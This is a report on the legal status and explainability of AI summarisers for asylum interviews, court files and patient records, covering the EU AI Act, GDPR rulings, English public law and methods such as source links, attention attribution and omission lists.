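A provider of an asylum summariser can cite the Commission's example. Transcripts, translations and neutral summaries prepare the file for an assessment the official has not yet made. The summary contains no score or recommended outcome. If every such tool were high-risk, a program that summarises an interview would face the same requirements as one that rates whether the applicant is lying.

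The opposing argument is that a summariser must select what to keep, whereas the Commission exempts a filing tool only if it leaves nothing out and does not rank documents by importance. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, describe exempt systems as having no effect on the substance of a decision, but an official who reads the summary instead of the transcript gets every fact from the tool, including any mistakes. The draft guidelines also treat a system that uses a live case to prioritise issues as materially influencing the examination.

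The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) warned before the draft appeared that unclear classification could create loopholes. It interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and reported that many people who develop, sell or use high-risk AI did not know how to assess it systematically. This is a reason for caution about letting providers decide for themselves whether they are exempt.

The exemption depends largely on whether a summary is "neutral", but the Commission offers no test for this. In the detention example, a summary that reports both the first answer and the later correction, with their question numbers, is neutral on any sensible reading. If it describes the applicant as "inconsistent about detention", it assesses credibility and loses the exemption. If it includes only the first answer, it contains no assessment but could do the most harm.

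The Commission would also deny the exemption to a summariser that adds elements the applicant never stated. A provider could argue that the Act's criterion is what a system is intended to do, and that hallucinations are unintended. That argument is reasonable if the fault is rare, but weak if the provider's own tests show that the tool regularly adds statements, because the provider then knows that the product does not do what the exemption describes.

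A stand-alone tool that reports statements neutrally has a good claim to the exemption if the official also reads the transcript. The Commission accepts that how people use a system can help show that its task is only preparatory. The claim is much weaker if the authority buys the tool so that officials no longer need to read the transcript. The claim fails if the summary is part of an assistant that also flags doubtful evidence, because the Commission assesses such combinations as a whole.

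The Commission says that a tool that identifies the relevant legal aspects of its sources and summarises them for a court is likely to be high-risk. A chronology falls outside the high-risk category as long as it draws no conclusions from the evidence, but it can still mislead if it leaves out an important event.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

An exemption also removes the affected person's right to an explanation. Under Article 86, that person can ask the deployer, here the authority or court that uses the system, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

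The right to an explanation covers decisions in which a human took part. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, says the provider does not have to answer requests for an explanation, but the provider's instructions should give the deployer the information needed to answer them.

An asylum authority might reply that software summarised the interview, and that the official read the summary and part of the transcript and refused the claim for the reasons in the decision letter. That reply could satisfy Article 86 without any source links. The applicant would not learn from it why the software left out the correction, and the authority may be unable to find out.

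The right's start date is also unclear. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so the right appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the timetable postpones Article 6, which makes the uses in Annex III high-risk, until 2 December 2027. An applicant can argue that Parliament would have postponed Article 86 too if it had meant to. An authority can reply that no system is legally high-risk yet, so the right has nothing to apply to. The authority's argument is more literal, but relying on it would be unwise when a short explanation takes so little effort.

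### Data protection: seeing the summary and challenging automation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies regardless of how the AI Act classifies a tool. Under Article 15, people can obtain a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, with some restrictions. A summary of someone's interview is mostly such data. In YS and Others (2014), a residence permit case under an earlier data protection law, the Court of Justice held that the right of access covered the facts about an applicant in an official's internal minute, but not the legal analysis. An applicant who sees "denies detention" in the summary can check those words against the transcript and ask the authority to correct them.

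Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that contain suitable safeguards. Where an organisation makes such decisions, Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Courts have interpreted these provisions in two rulings on credit checks.

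The first, SCHUFA (case C-634/21), dates from December 2023. A lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Here, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. Otherwise, the lender would have made the decision without knowing how the score was produced, and the agency, which did know, would have owed no explanation.

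In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula alone is not enough. Showing how different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

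The phrase "actually applied" comes closer to requiring faithful explanations than anything in the AI Act's provisions on explanation. A plausible account of how such a system might have reached its result would not meet that standard. A useful way to adapt the Court's suggestion to summaries would be to remove the applicant's correction from the transcript, run the tool again and see whether the summary changes. If it does not, the correction probably had no influence on the original summary.

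### Could a summary be an automated decision?

Neither ruling concerned a summary, so the argument for applying Article 22 must rely on analogy. Software writes the summary without human help, just as SCHUFA's software calculated the score, and an official who reads nothing else draws strongly on it. The gap in protection is also similar, because the official cannot explain how the tool chose what to include.

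The main argument against treating a neutral summary as a decision is that, unlike a score, it does not point towards a result. An official who reads "The applicant describes two arrests and provides a medical report" must still decide whether the account is true and whether it meets the legal test. Someone who knew only the summary could not reliably predict the outcome. If heavy reliance on information were enough to make it a decision, an automatic translation of the interview might also count as one.

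A neutral summary that the official evaluates therefore probably falls outside Article 22. Article 22 probably does apply if the summary contains a conclusion, such as "account not credible", and officials nearly always follow it. The hardest case is a summary that states no conclusion but leaves the official only one realistic choice. For example, if the claim depends on past detention, the phrase "denies detention" may lead to refusal almost as surely as a low score does. A court could reasonably apply SCHUFA to such a summary, but it would be extending the ruling.

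An authority can check how close it is to this line by recording how often officials open the transcript and how long they spend on it, then giving a sample of cases to colleagues who see only the transcript. Frequent differences in outcome would suggest that the summaries are determining decisions. This evidence is also relevant to the AI Act exemption, which depends on the summary having very little influence.

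If a summary counts as an automated decision under Article 22, the authority needs a law that permits such decisions with safeguards, or one of the other exceptions. Article 22 sets stricter conditions for data on religion, political opinions or health, which asylum files often contain.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a different test, which treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. British courts may consider the two European rulings but do not have to follow them. Officials are probably involved enough if they think about a summary and write proper reasons, but probably not if they approve whatever suggestion appears on the screen.

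### English public law: rules for relying on someone else's summary

Officials relied on summaries, usually by junior colleagues, long before software wrote them. In England, someone whose request an official has refused can seek judicial review, in which a court decides whether the official acted lawfully. The duties below apply to the decision and do not regulate the software directly.

In Tameside (1976), the House of Lords said that an official must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer the right question. Courts give officials considerable freedom to decide how far to inquire, and working from a summary is not unlawful in itself. But an official who knows that a tool often misses late corrections, and still does not open the transcript, will struggle to show that this was reasonable.

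The official must also take relevant matters into account. An Australian case, Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend (1986), closely resembles the detention example. A minister decided on a land grant after reading a departmental brief that left out a mining company's later correction about the location of its uranium deposit. The High Court of Australia held that the minister was bound to consider the correction and had failed to do so, even though he had never seen it.

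The English Court of Appeal drew on that case in National Association of Health Stores (2005), which concerned a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava. It held that ministers need not know everything their civil servants know, but that their briefings must include whatever the law requires them to consider. This covers matters that a statute makes compulsory and matters so obviously important that no reasonable official would ignore them. The challenge failed because the omitted detail was neither. A briefing can leave out a material detail and still pass this test, so an authority should aim to include more than the legal minimum.

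A mistake of fact can also make a decision unlawful. In E v Secretary of State for the Home Department (2004), an asylum case, the Court of Appeal set four conditions: there was a mistake about an existing fact, the true position is uncontentious and objectively verifiable, neither the claimant nor their advisers were responsible for the mistake, and it played a material part in the reasoning. Whether the authorities detained an applicant is often disputed, but there is usually no dispute about whether the applicant corrected an answer, because the transcript records it. A refusal that relies on "denies detention" could therefore meet all four conditions.

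Fairness normally means that people can put their case and answer the main points against them, as the House of Lords held in Doody (1993). This does little good if their answer never reaches the person who decides. In Jeffs v New Zealand Dairy Production and Marketing Board (1966), a board made a decision after a committee heard the witnesses, but the committee's report did not set out what they had said. The Privy Council found the decision unlawful. It accepted that an accurate summary may sometimes be enough if it adequately conveys the evidence and submissions. The same standard suits an automated summary, which can replace the evidence only if it is accurate and full enough for the decision.

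English law has no general duty to give reasons, but statutes often impose one, and fairness can require reasons too. In South Bucks v Porter (2004), the House of Lords held that reasons must let the reader understand why the official decided as they did on the main disputed issues. A source link may help the official write those reasons, but it cannot replace them. A model's explanation of its own summary cannot replace them either, because explaining why the model omitted an answer does not justify refusing the applicant.

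An authority facing judicial review must be candid with the court about how it made its decision. It should keep the summary that the official saw, because a newly generated one may be different.

### What judges and lawyers must check

Judges in England and Wales may use AI to summarise long texts. The October 2025 edition of the judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI): Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* lists this as a potentially useful task, but judges must take care that the summary is accurate and read the underlying documents themselves. They are personally responsible for what they issue in their name, but do not generally have to disclose how they prepared a judgment.

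In VP Evans v HMRC (2025), Judge Christopher McNall of the First-tier Tribunal's Tax Chamber chose to disclose that he had used AI to summarise the documents. He used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which the judiciary makes available to judges. He treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use AI for legal research, and he stressed that the evaluation of the arguments was entirely his own.

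He also explained why the case was suitable. It was a case-management application that he could decide from written submissions, without holding a hearing or judging anyone's honesty. The parties had written the submissions, so they could easily spot a mistake in his description of them. None of these reasons would apply to a summary of an asylum interview, where credibility is often the central issue and the applicant may never see the summary.

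The Administrative Office of the US Courts circulated interim guidance to the federal courts in July 2025. It permits judges and staff to use AI but cautions them against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases. Under the guidance, users should independently verify AI output and consider whether to disclose its use. Individual courts can set their own policies.

Two incidents that became public in the same month showed why such checks matter. Judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate each withdrew an order that contained serious errors, and both later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that staff had used AI. Wingate's law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to synthesise information from the case's public docket, a task close to summarising. The draft went out before the usual review.

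American lawyers have more detailed advice on how much to check. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association's ethics committee concluded that how much a lawyer should verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not need to read every one if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set, compared the summaries with the documents and found them accurate. The opinion interprets the association's model rules, so it is influential but does not bind state regulators.

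Checking a sample of summaries is sensible for a low-risk review of similar contracts, but finding no errors in the sample does not rule out errors in the rest. If a lawyer checks 30 summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 summaries with no errors. Even then, the result is weak evidence about documents unlike those in the sample, and a single missed clause may matter more than the average error rate.

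The AI problems that have reached English courts have mostly involved lawyers citing cases that AI had invented. In Ayinde (2025), the High Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check its output against authoritative sources before relying on it. A lawyer who gives a court an unchecked AI summary of the evidence runs a similar risk of misleading the court.

### The three uses under these rules

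The court index is the easiest to justify. In the EU, a tool that lists documents by date and type is probably either outside the justice entry or exempt from high-risk status. That changes if the tool labels documents as "useful" or "less useful", because the Commission does not regard such value judgements as a narrow procedural task. The only explanation a judge needs is page references. Court staff can compare the number of documents in the bundle with the number in the index, and the parties can report anything missing.

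A pre-reading note selects facts and arguments, so an EU court should expect it to be classed as high-risk from December 2027. An English judge may use one, but only alongside the documents. A judge who first reads a note that plays down one side's best argument may give that argument less attention in the bundle. Source links would not reveal a missing argument, but the court could send the note to both parties before the hearing and invite corrections. No general rule requires this, though it would catch many omissions with little effort.

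A tool summarising an applicant's evidence for an official might write "denies detention", and the authority might refuse the claim without the official opening the transcript. In the EU, if the tool is exempt, the applicant cannot use Article 86 but can still ask for the personal data in the summary. If officials follow such summaries almost automatically, the applicant can also argue that SCHUFA applies and demand to know how the tool handled the correction. In England, the applicant could claim that the official ignored relevant evidence and made a material mistake of fact.

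A lawyer's chance of catching an error in the summary depends largely on how the authority words its refusal. If the authority writes that the applicant denied ever being in detention, a lawyer can find the correction in the transcript within minutes, but if it writes only that it does not accept the applicant's account of past persecution, the lawyer has no reason to suspect the summary. An authority that wants to find such mistakes should name the evidence behind each reason, tell the applicant that software summarised the interview, and send the summary with the decision.

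## Choosing the form of explanation

The rules for health and legal summaries set few requirements for the form of an explanation. FDA wants clinicians to be able to review the basis of a recommendation, and Article 86 of the AI Act provides a right to a clear and meaningful explanation, but neither specifies whether that should be a link, a quotation or a list. Whoever builds or buys the system has to choose, and the right choice depends on who will read the explanation and what they have to decide.

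### What each reader needs to know

A clinician or official reading a summary has to make a decision, often within minutes. They need to know where each statement comes from so that they can check the few that the decision depends on. These are the statements about medicines for the patient who was taking warfarin, and the statements about detention for the asylum applicant.

Patients and applicants want to know what is written about them in the summary and whether it is right. They often know facts that are missing or wrong in the source. A highlighted transcript or a table of scores is of little use to them. They need the summary itself, in a language they can read, and a way to correct it.

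An auditor needs to know what the system tends to leave out, rather than decide about any one person. Such tendencies only appear across many summaries, so no single explanation can show them.

### Source links added after writing

The simplest method leaves the summariser alone and looks for evidence once it has finished:

1. Split the summary into separate statements.
2. Search the source for the passage closest in meaning to each statement.
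3. Ask a language model whether that passage supports the statement, and discard it if not. Some systems skip this step.
4. Attach a link to the passage.

This works with any summariser, including one whose inner workings the hospital cannot inspect, and it costs one search per statement.

A link found by searching for text that agrees with a summary statement typically fails by missing text that contradicts it. For example, the words "on warfarin" closely match the admission medicines list, so the link points to that list. The doctors' later entry contradicts the statement and may rank lower in the search. The link may also be unfaithful, which only a separate test can reveal.

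### Word-for-word quotations

A quotation lets the reader see the evidence without opening another document. The model writes a statement and copies a short passage from the source to support it. Ordinary software then searches the source for the same words. This check takes very little computation and catches invented quotations.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well such quotations support the claims they accompany. They gave 14 models from six companies relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, along with 222 synthetic clinical questions. The models had to answer in two or three sentences and attach a quotation to every clinical claim. The researchers then checked whether each claim had a quotation, whether the quotation was in the guideline, and whether the quotation alone supported every point of the claim.

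Eleven of the models attached a genuine quotation to at least 90% of their claims. Far fewer claims passed the last check.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims that the quotation fully supports | Fully supported, with a stricter instruction | Fully supported, after a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 88.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
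| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 45.8% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 30.9% | 38.6% |

The stronger models rarely gave quotations unrelated to the claim. Usually the quotation supported part of the claim and the model had added a detail. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation gave only the dose and purpose, not the starting date. Less often, a model made a recommendation stronger than the guideline did or extended it to more patients. A summary of the warfarin record could fail in the same way. The quotation "warfarin stopped" would support only part of the summary "Warfarin stopped after a bleed; restart only after review".

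Some of the shortfall came from the instructions, which asked for a short passage. When the researchers asked instead for a passage that supported every point, the share of quoted claims with full support rose by 11.3 percentage points on average, and the quotations became about a quarter longer. Longer claims were also harder to support, though this did not explain the whole gap between models. A buyer can therefore improve a system by changing the instructions to ask for one fact per sentence and a quotation that covers all of it. Longer quotations take up more screen space, and even with the original instruction, GPT-5 mini's quotations averaged 196 characters and its claims 165.

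For the last column of the table, the researchers had another model search the same guideline sections for the missing evidence. It found a genuine passage for most of the partly supported claims, including 316 of 345 from Claude Opus 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that many claims were based on what the model had read. That is likely, but the result also shows how easily a later search can find support for a claim, whatever led the model to write it.

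The exact percentages depend on which language model judges the quotations. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the original judge, agreed well with two of the researchers on a sample of 70 claims. But when Grok 4.3 judged the same quotations, GPT-5 mini's rate of full support among quoted claims fell from 79.0% to 65.9%.

The study also used favourable material. Each question came from a guideline section that answered it, and guidelines, unlike patient records, seldom contradict themselves. The summary statement "On warfarin", shown with the supporting line from the admission list, would pass all the checks even if the patient's record contradicted it forty pages later.

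### Choosing passages first

A system can also select the evidence before it writes. It ranks the sentences of the source and gives the summariser only the highest-ranked ones. The discarded sentences cannot have influenced the wording, so anything the model used from the source must be in the sentences it received. The discarded sentences also provide a record of what the system left out. The model can still add things it learned in training, so the method does not guarantee a faithful summary.

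*AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) uses this method as the first stage of a longer process. A language model processes each sentence of a clinical note separately, and the system scores the sentence using the model's attention, the weights that determine how strongly it draws on each part of a text. The system keeps a fixed proportion of the sentences, and a second stage drafts the summary from them. This requires one short pass per sentence, but leaves the drafting stage less text to process.

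A system that scores each sentence alone typically fails by discarding the sentence that mattered. It cannot detect that "warfarin stopped" overrides the admission list, so it might keep the list and drop the entry. The published formula would also normally give every sentence the same score. It adds up all the attention weights in a sentence and divides by the number of attention heads (the parts of the model that compute the weights in parallel) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), but each token's weights normally add up to one. Anyone who reuses the method should check what the code does.

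### Scores from attention

Attention can also show which part of the source the model was drawing on while it wrote a particular sentence. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, built a tool called ClinTrace that works as follows:

1. Split the source into sentences.
2. For each token the model writes, average its attention weights over all the model's layers and heads.
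3. Add up the averages within each source sentence, and assign the token to the sentence with the highest total.
4. Link the summary sentence to every source sentence to which at least a set share of its tokens point.

The researchers tested ClinTrace on 1,662 online consultations and 1,603 radiology reports with two small models, the general-purpose Qwen3-8B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which has extra medical training. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, marked which source sentences supported each summary sentence, and the researchers compared ClinTrace's links with those marks. They used the F1 score, which reaches 100 only if a method finds all the right sentences and no wrong ones.

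| Method | Radiology reports (Qwen / HuatuoGPT) | Text-only consultations (Qwen / HuatuoGPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (ClinTrace) | 92 / 97 | 88 / 94 |
| Similarity search with the model's own encoder | 35 / 36 | 40 / 39 |
| The model names its own sources | 29 / 33 | 34 / 42 |
| Random choice | 27 / 28 | 31 / 30 |

The gap is large, but the similarity search did not use software built for searching, so a good commercial search tool should do better. The sources were also short. Random choice would score far lower on a file of several hundred pages, and ClinTrace might too.

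A high score means that the links lead to supporting text, which a clinician needs to check the summary. It does not show that this text caused the model to write the sentence, because the reference marks recorded only which text supported it. Yan and colleagues themselves describe attention as correlational, not causal.

They say this needs no extra computation, because the model calculates its attention weights anyway. However, the hospital or its supplier must have access to those weights, and companies that sell models as an online service do not normally provide them. Storing the weights can also take a lot of memory. In a master's thesis, *Enhancing the Explainability of Transformer-Based Abstractive Summarization Models*, Panawenna (2025) used a machine with 334.6 GB of memory for attention experiments on documents of under 2,000 words, four times as much memory as for the other experiments.

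### Scores from removing part of the source

A more direct way to find out whether a passage mattered is to take it away. The leave-one-out score compares how probable the model finds its own statement with and without the passage:

score(*i*) = log P(*y* | *D*) − log P(*y* | *D* without *i*)

Here *D* is the source, *i* is the passage removed and *y* is the statement. P is the probability the model assigns to the exact wording of the statement, with the instructions and the earlier part of the summary unchanged. A positive score means the passage made the statement more likely, a score near zero means it made little difference, and a negative score means it made the statement less likely.

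Suppose the model gives "on warfarin" a probability of 0.60 with the full record. Without the admission list, the probability falls to 0.03, so the list scores ln(0.60/0.03), or about 3.0. Without the doctors' later entry, it stays at 0.60, so that entry scores zero. The developer then knows that the model used the list and gave the later entry no weight. If the entry had made "on warfarin" less likely, removing it would have raised the probability, and its score would have been negative.

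The method takes more computation as the source gets longer. Researchers at Stanford University assembled a set of 5,000 hospital admissions with about 580 sentences per admission, so scoring every sentence would take about 580 further runs over the record. Removing whole entries or documents first, and then only the sentences in those that matter, takes far fewer runs. The method also requires the model's probabilities. An auditor who lacks them can compare summaries generated with and without the passage, preferably several of each because the output varies.

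Removing passages one at a time most often fails when a document repeats information. Clinical notes often copy one another, and if four notes mention warfarin, removing any one of them changes little. All four then score near zero even though the model relied on them together. Removing every mention at once avoids this, but only if someone has found them all. Masking a passage with neutral text keeps the document's layout intact but has the same weakness. Both removal and masking can also leave text that reads oddly, and the model may be reacting to that.

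### The model's own reasons

A self-explanation is the easiest kind of explanation to obtain. The user asks the model where a statement came from or why it omitted something, and the model answers in a few more sentences of fluent prose.

The model may have no reliable access to what led it to write the summary. When Yan and colleagues asked two models to name their own sources, the results were mostly only slightly better than random choice. Both models are small, and the larger ones in the quotation study were much better at supplying real evidence, but finding evidence is a different ability from reporting one's own reasons.

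Panawenna tried to give explanations of omissions a firmer basis. The method selects source sentences that had little influence on the summary but contain key phrases of the document. ChatGPT-4o then receives the document, the summary and those sentences, and writes about 100 tokens on what is missing and why. Medical professionals compared these explanations with ones that ChatGPT-4o wrote from the document and summary alone, and gave them average ratings of 3.17 and 3.16 respectively on a five-point scale.

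The study covered only five research articles and no patient records, but information from inside the summariser made almost no difference to what readers thought of the explanation. ChatGPT-4o was also used to explain choices that another model had made. Readers may find the list of missing facts useful because they can check it against the document, but the reasons given are closer to guesses.

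### Lists of what was left out

An unsupported statement is at least visible on the page. To find an omission, someone has to go through the source, decide what is important and then see whether the summary covers it. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, the Stanford researchers who assembled the 5,000 admissions, automate this for summaries of a hospital stay:

1. Take past admissions in which clinicians wrote the summary themselves, and have a language model label which sentences of the notes the summary reflects.
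2. Train a small model to predict, from the whole admission, which sentences a clinician would include.
3. For a new admission, rank all the sentences and keep the top 100.
4. Ask a language model whether the new summary covers each of these, and list the ones it does not.

The ranking model takes into account each sentence's context, including when during the stay it was written. Checking a summary took 17.7 to 19.5 seconds and cost 3 to 13 US cents. Using a language model to assess the importance of every sentence cost about six times as much.

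In a blinded review, two board-certified clinicians assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of 25 admissions. For each summary, they saw up to ten suspected omissions from OmitEHR and up to ten from a system that used a language model for the ranking as well. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of OmitEHR's suggestions per summary and 3.3 of the other system's. Requiring both clinicians to agree would presumably lower these counts. People also differ over what a summary should reflect. When two clinicians independently labelled 300 sentences, their agreement was 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

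OmitEHR learns what is important from summaries that clinicians wrote in the past, so it will treat information they usually left out as unimportant. If discharge summaries at a hospital seldom mentioned that a patient lived alone, the list will seldom mention it either. The method also needs an archive of human-written summaries, and hospitals that now draft their summaries with language models are no longer adding to one.

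### Withholding or correcting weak statements

A system can also screen for weakly grounded statements before the reader sees them. ClinTrace gives every summary sentence a groundedness score. For each token in the sentence, it finds the source sentence that received the most attention and takes that sentence's attention total. It then combines these totals, for example by averaging them. A low score means the model's attention was spread thinly over the source. ClinTrace withholds sentences that score below a threshold and flags them for the clinician.

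With HuatuoGPT, Claude Opus 4.6 judged 61.7% of the sentences to be fully supported. Among the sentences that remained, this share rose to 72.6% when ClinTrace withheld the lowest-scoring fifth and to 80.4% when it withheld 60% of the output.

By these numbers, the withheld fifth of sentences contained about 43% of the faulty ones. More than a quarter of the sentences still on the screen lacked full support, and nearly one in five of the withheld sentences were fully supported. Withholding also creates omissions, so the screen should mark each gap and let the clinician open the withheld sentence.

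The method hardly worked with Qwen. A supported sentence scored higher than an unsupported one 59% of the time with Qwen and 77% of the time with HuatuoGPT, where guessing would give 50%. These are the results Yan and colleagues reported for the best way of combining each model's scores. They suggest that medical training sharpens a model's attention, but two models are too few to establish that. A buyer should ask for this result for the model used in the product.

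AgenticSum rewrites weak sentences instead of withholding them. It checks each sentence of the draft by measuring how much of the model's attention went to the source rather than to the words it had already written, and by using a language model to judge whether the full note explicitly supports the sentence. If either result is poor, it flags the sentence and rewrites only that one. The process repeats until the attention scores settle, no new sentence is flagged, or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. A flagged sentence can therefore remain in the final summary, and a well-designed product would show the flag.

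Correcting single sentences improved quality more than selecting the input. On hospital notes, adding the correction stage raised BLEU-2, which measures overlap in single words and word pairs with a human summary, from 5.61 to 7.85, whereas selection alone had mixed effects. Piya and Beheshti also showed 23 people three notes, each with an ordinary draft and AgenticSum's revision. Average ratings for the severity of unsupported content fell from 3.7–4.1 out of 5 to about 2. All three ordinary drafts contained such content, and only some of the raters had medical degrees, so the survey shows that the method can repair a bad draft but is weaker evidence of how often it would help.

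The correction stage uses only the sentences that the selection stage kept. Suppose the check flags "on warfarin" because the full note records that the doctors stopped the drug, but the selection stage dropped that entry. The correction stage can delete the line but lacks the information to fix it. The unsupported statement then becomes an omission, and Piya and Beheshti acknowledge that their method does not deal with subtle omissions.

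### Are source links enough?

Some developers and buyers hold that a good source link is all the explanation a summary needs. Readers can check the statement against the linked passage, so they do not have to trust the model's explanation of its own output. Links are also inexpensive to provide and work with any model. A junior doctor who summarises a file gives references but does not explain at length why the rest was left out. If a model did so, someone would have to check that explanation too.

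There is also some evidence that showing people more information does not make them check more. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a display that marks unsupported claims in answers to questions about research papers, and relevant claims that the answers omit. Twenty-six researchers used both this display and a version with ordinary source citations. They trusted the model less with the fuller display but relied on its text just as much, and their comments suggested that the extra information cluttered the screen. They were editing academic text under time pressure, so clinicians and officials might behave differently.

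The opposing view is that links explain only what the summary contains. They cannot show an omission, a shift of emphasis or a later correction, so readers also need an account of how the system selected its material. In an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries that Lin and colleagues cite, clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations. If that ratio is typical, links address the less common problem.

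The warfarin record supports this objection. The link from "on warfarin" leads to an entry that a later one overrides, and quoting that entry would only make the mistake look more convincing. ClinTrace would probably not withhold the line, because a model that copied it from the admission list would have attended strongly to that list.

Linking a statement to every entry about the same medicine, newest first, instead of to its best match would solve part of the problem. The clinician would then see the doctors' decision before the admission list. This works only if the summary mentions warfarin. If it does not, an omission list may help, provided that the entry ranks among the top 100 sentences. The list might also catch a summary that wrongly says "on warfarin". Under OmitEHR's instructions, a sentence counts as covered only if it supports something in the summary, and the entry "warfarin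 stopped after bleed" does not support that claim.

The detention interview is harder to search than a hospital record, but it is much shorter and so easier to check in full. When the applicant corrects the first answer 75 questions later, they may say that the police kept them at the station for two nights, without using the word "detained". A keyword search would miss this, so the system has to search by meaning and show both answers with their question numbers. A language model could also compare every answer with the summary and list those the summary does not cover, without first having to predict which are important. At the prices in the OmitEHR study, that should cost well under a dollar per interview. Training the system to judge importance from old official summaries would be a poor substitute, since it could learn to ignore whatever officials used to ignore.

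Neither links to the source nor lists of omissions reveal misleading emphasis. A summary might open with the applicant's two minor inconsistencies and leave the detention to the last line, with correct references throughout. An official who reads only that summary has nothing to compare it with, but an auditor can compare the order and tone of many summaries, or change one detail of the source and see how the summary changes, as Rickman did with gender.

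The critics of links are therefore right about what links miss, but their remedy is too broad. Written reasons for a selection are hard to verify, and if the model overlooked the correction, there was no reason for omitting it. It is more useful to show readers the omitted material itself, with a link to each passage. This keeps the main advantage of source links, because readers can still check everything against the source.

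Links to the source are enough on their own when a missing fact would do little harm or when the reader will go through the source anyway, as with a court index. A decision that depends on the latest entry or on a single answer needs more than links.

### Matching the form to the reader and the decision

None of these studies tested explanations on patients or applicants, so the table's recommendations for these groups are based on reasoning rather than trials. The other rows combine methods that researchers have tested separately, mostly on shorter or simpler sources than a full patient record or asylum file.

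| Reader | Decision | Form of explanation | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician at a routine visit | Whether to continue, stop or restart a medicine | A quotation for each statement, and all entries on that medicine, newest first | Entries in documents that the system could not read |
| Emergency clinician | What to give in the next few minutes | The latest dated entries on medicines, allergies and bleeding, word for word | Anything recorded elsewhere in the file |
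| Doctor signing a discharge letter | Whether the letter is complete | Source links, and a short list of important facts left out | Facts that clinicians at the hospital have usually left out |
| Asylum official | Whether to accept the applicant's account | Question numbers for every answer on each disputed point, and a list of answers that the summary does not cover | One-sided emphasis |
| Judge with a pre-reading note | Which issues to explore at the hearing | Page references, and a list of arguments left out for each side | Emphasis, unless the parties can comment on the note |
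| Patient or applicant | Whether to ask for a correction | The full summary in plain language, quotations from what they said, and a way to reply | Mistakes in records that they have never seen |
| Auditor | Whether the system should stay in use | Counts of omitted, withheld and corrected statements by type, and comparisons after changing one detail of the source | Rare errors |
| Developer | What to repair after an error | Leave-one-out scores for the wrong statement, with repeated passages removed together | Influence from the model's training |

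## Measuring errors in clinical summaries

Source links and omission lists help a clinician check one summary. A hospital deciding whether to buy or keep a summariser also needs to know how often it makes errors, and published error rates are hard to use for this. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of summarisers, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Part of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

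### Counting errors claim by claim

A hospital can measure the rate on its own patients as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of real cases. Add extra cases of the kinds most likely to go wrong, such as long stays and changed medicines, and report these separately.
2. Split each summary into single claims.
3. Compare each claim with the whole source, and mark it as supported, contradicted or absent.
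4. Search the source for material omissions.
5. Grade the harm each error could do if nobody corrected it.
6. Report the errors, the number of claims and summaries checked, and a 95% interval.

The summary line "Warfarin stopped after a bleed; restart only after review" contains three claims: the doctors stopped the drug, they did so after a bleed, and they may restart it only after review. Someone who judges the line as a whole may approve it even if one claim is wrong.

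The admission list supports the single claim "on warfarin", but the doctors' later entry overrides it, so the correct mark is "contradicted". Reviewers will reach that answer only if they are instructed to look for every mention of the drug and go by the latest decision. Separating "contradicted" from "absent" also helps the developer, because a claim marked "contradicted" suggests that the model misread or overlooked an entry, while one marked "absent" suggests that it added something of its own.

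Two clinicians should mark each claim independently, with a third to settle disagreements. To check for omissions, a clinician should ideally list the facts the next reader will need and only then see the summary, because a fluent summary can shape the clinician's idea of what was important.

Harm scales vary. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) call an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They then rate the error's likelihood and the severity of its possible consequences on five levels each, and combine the two ratings. The death of one patient is at the second-highest level of severity, below the death of several. An error that led a clinician to restart warfarin after a bleed would be at that level, however rarely the summariser made it.

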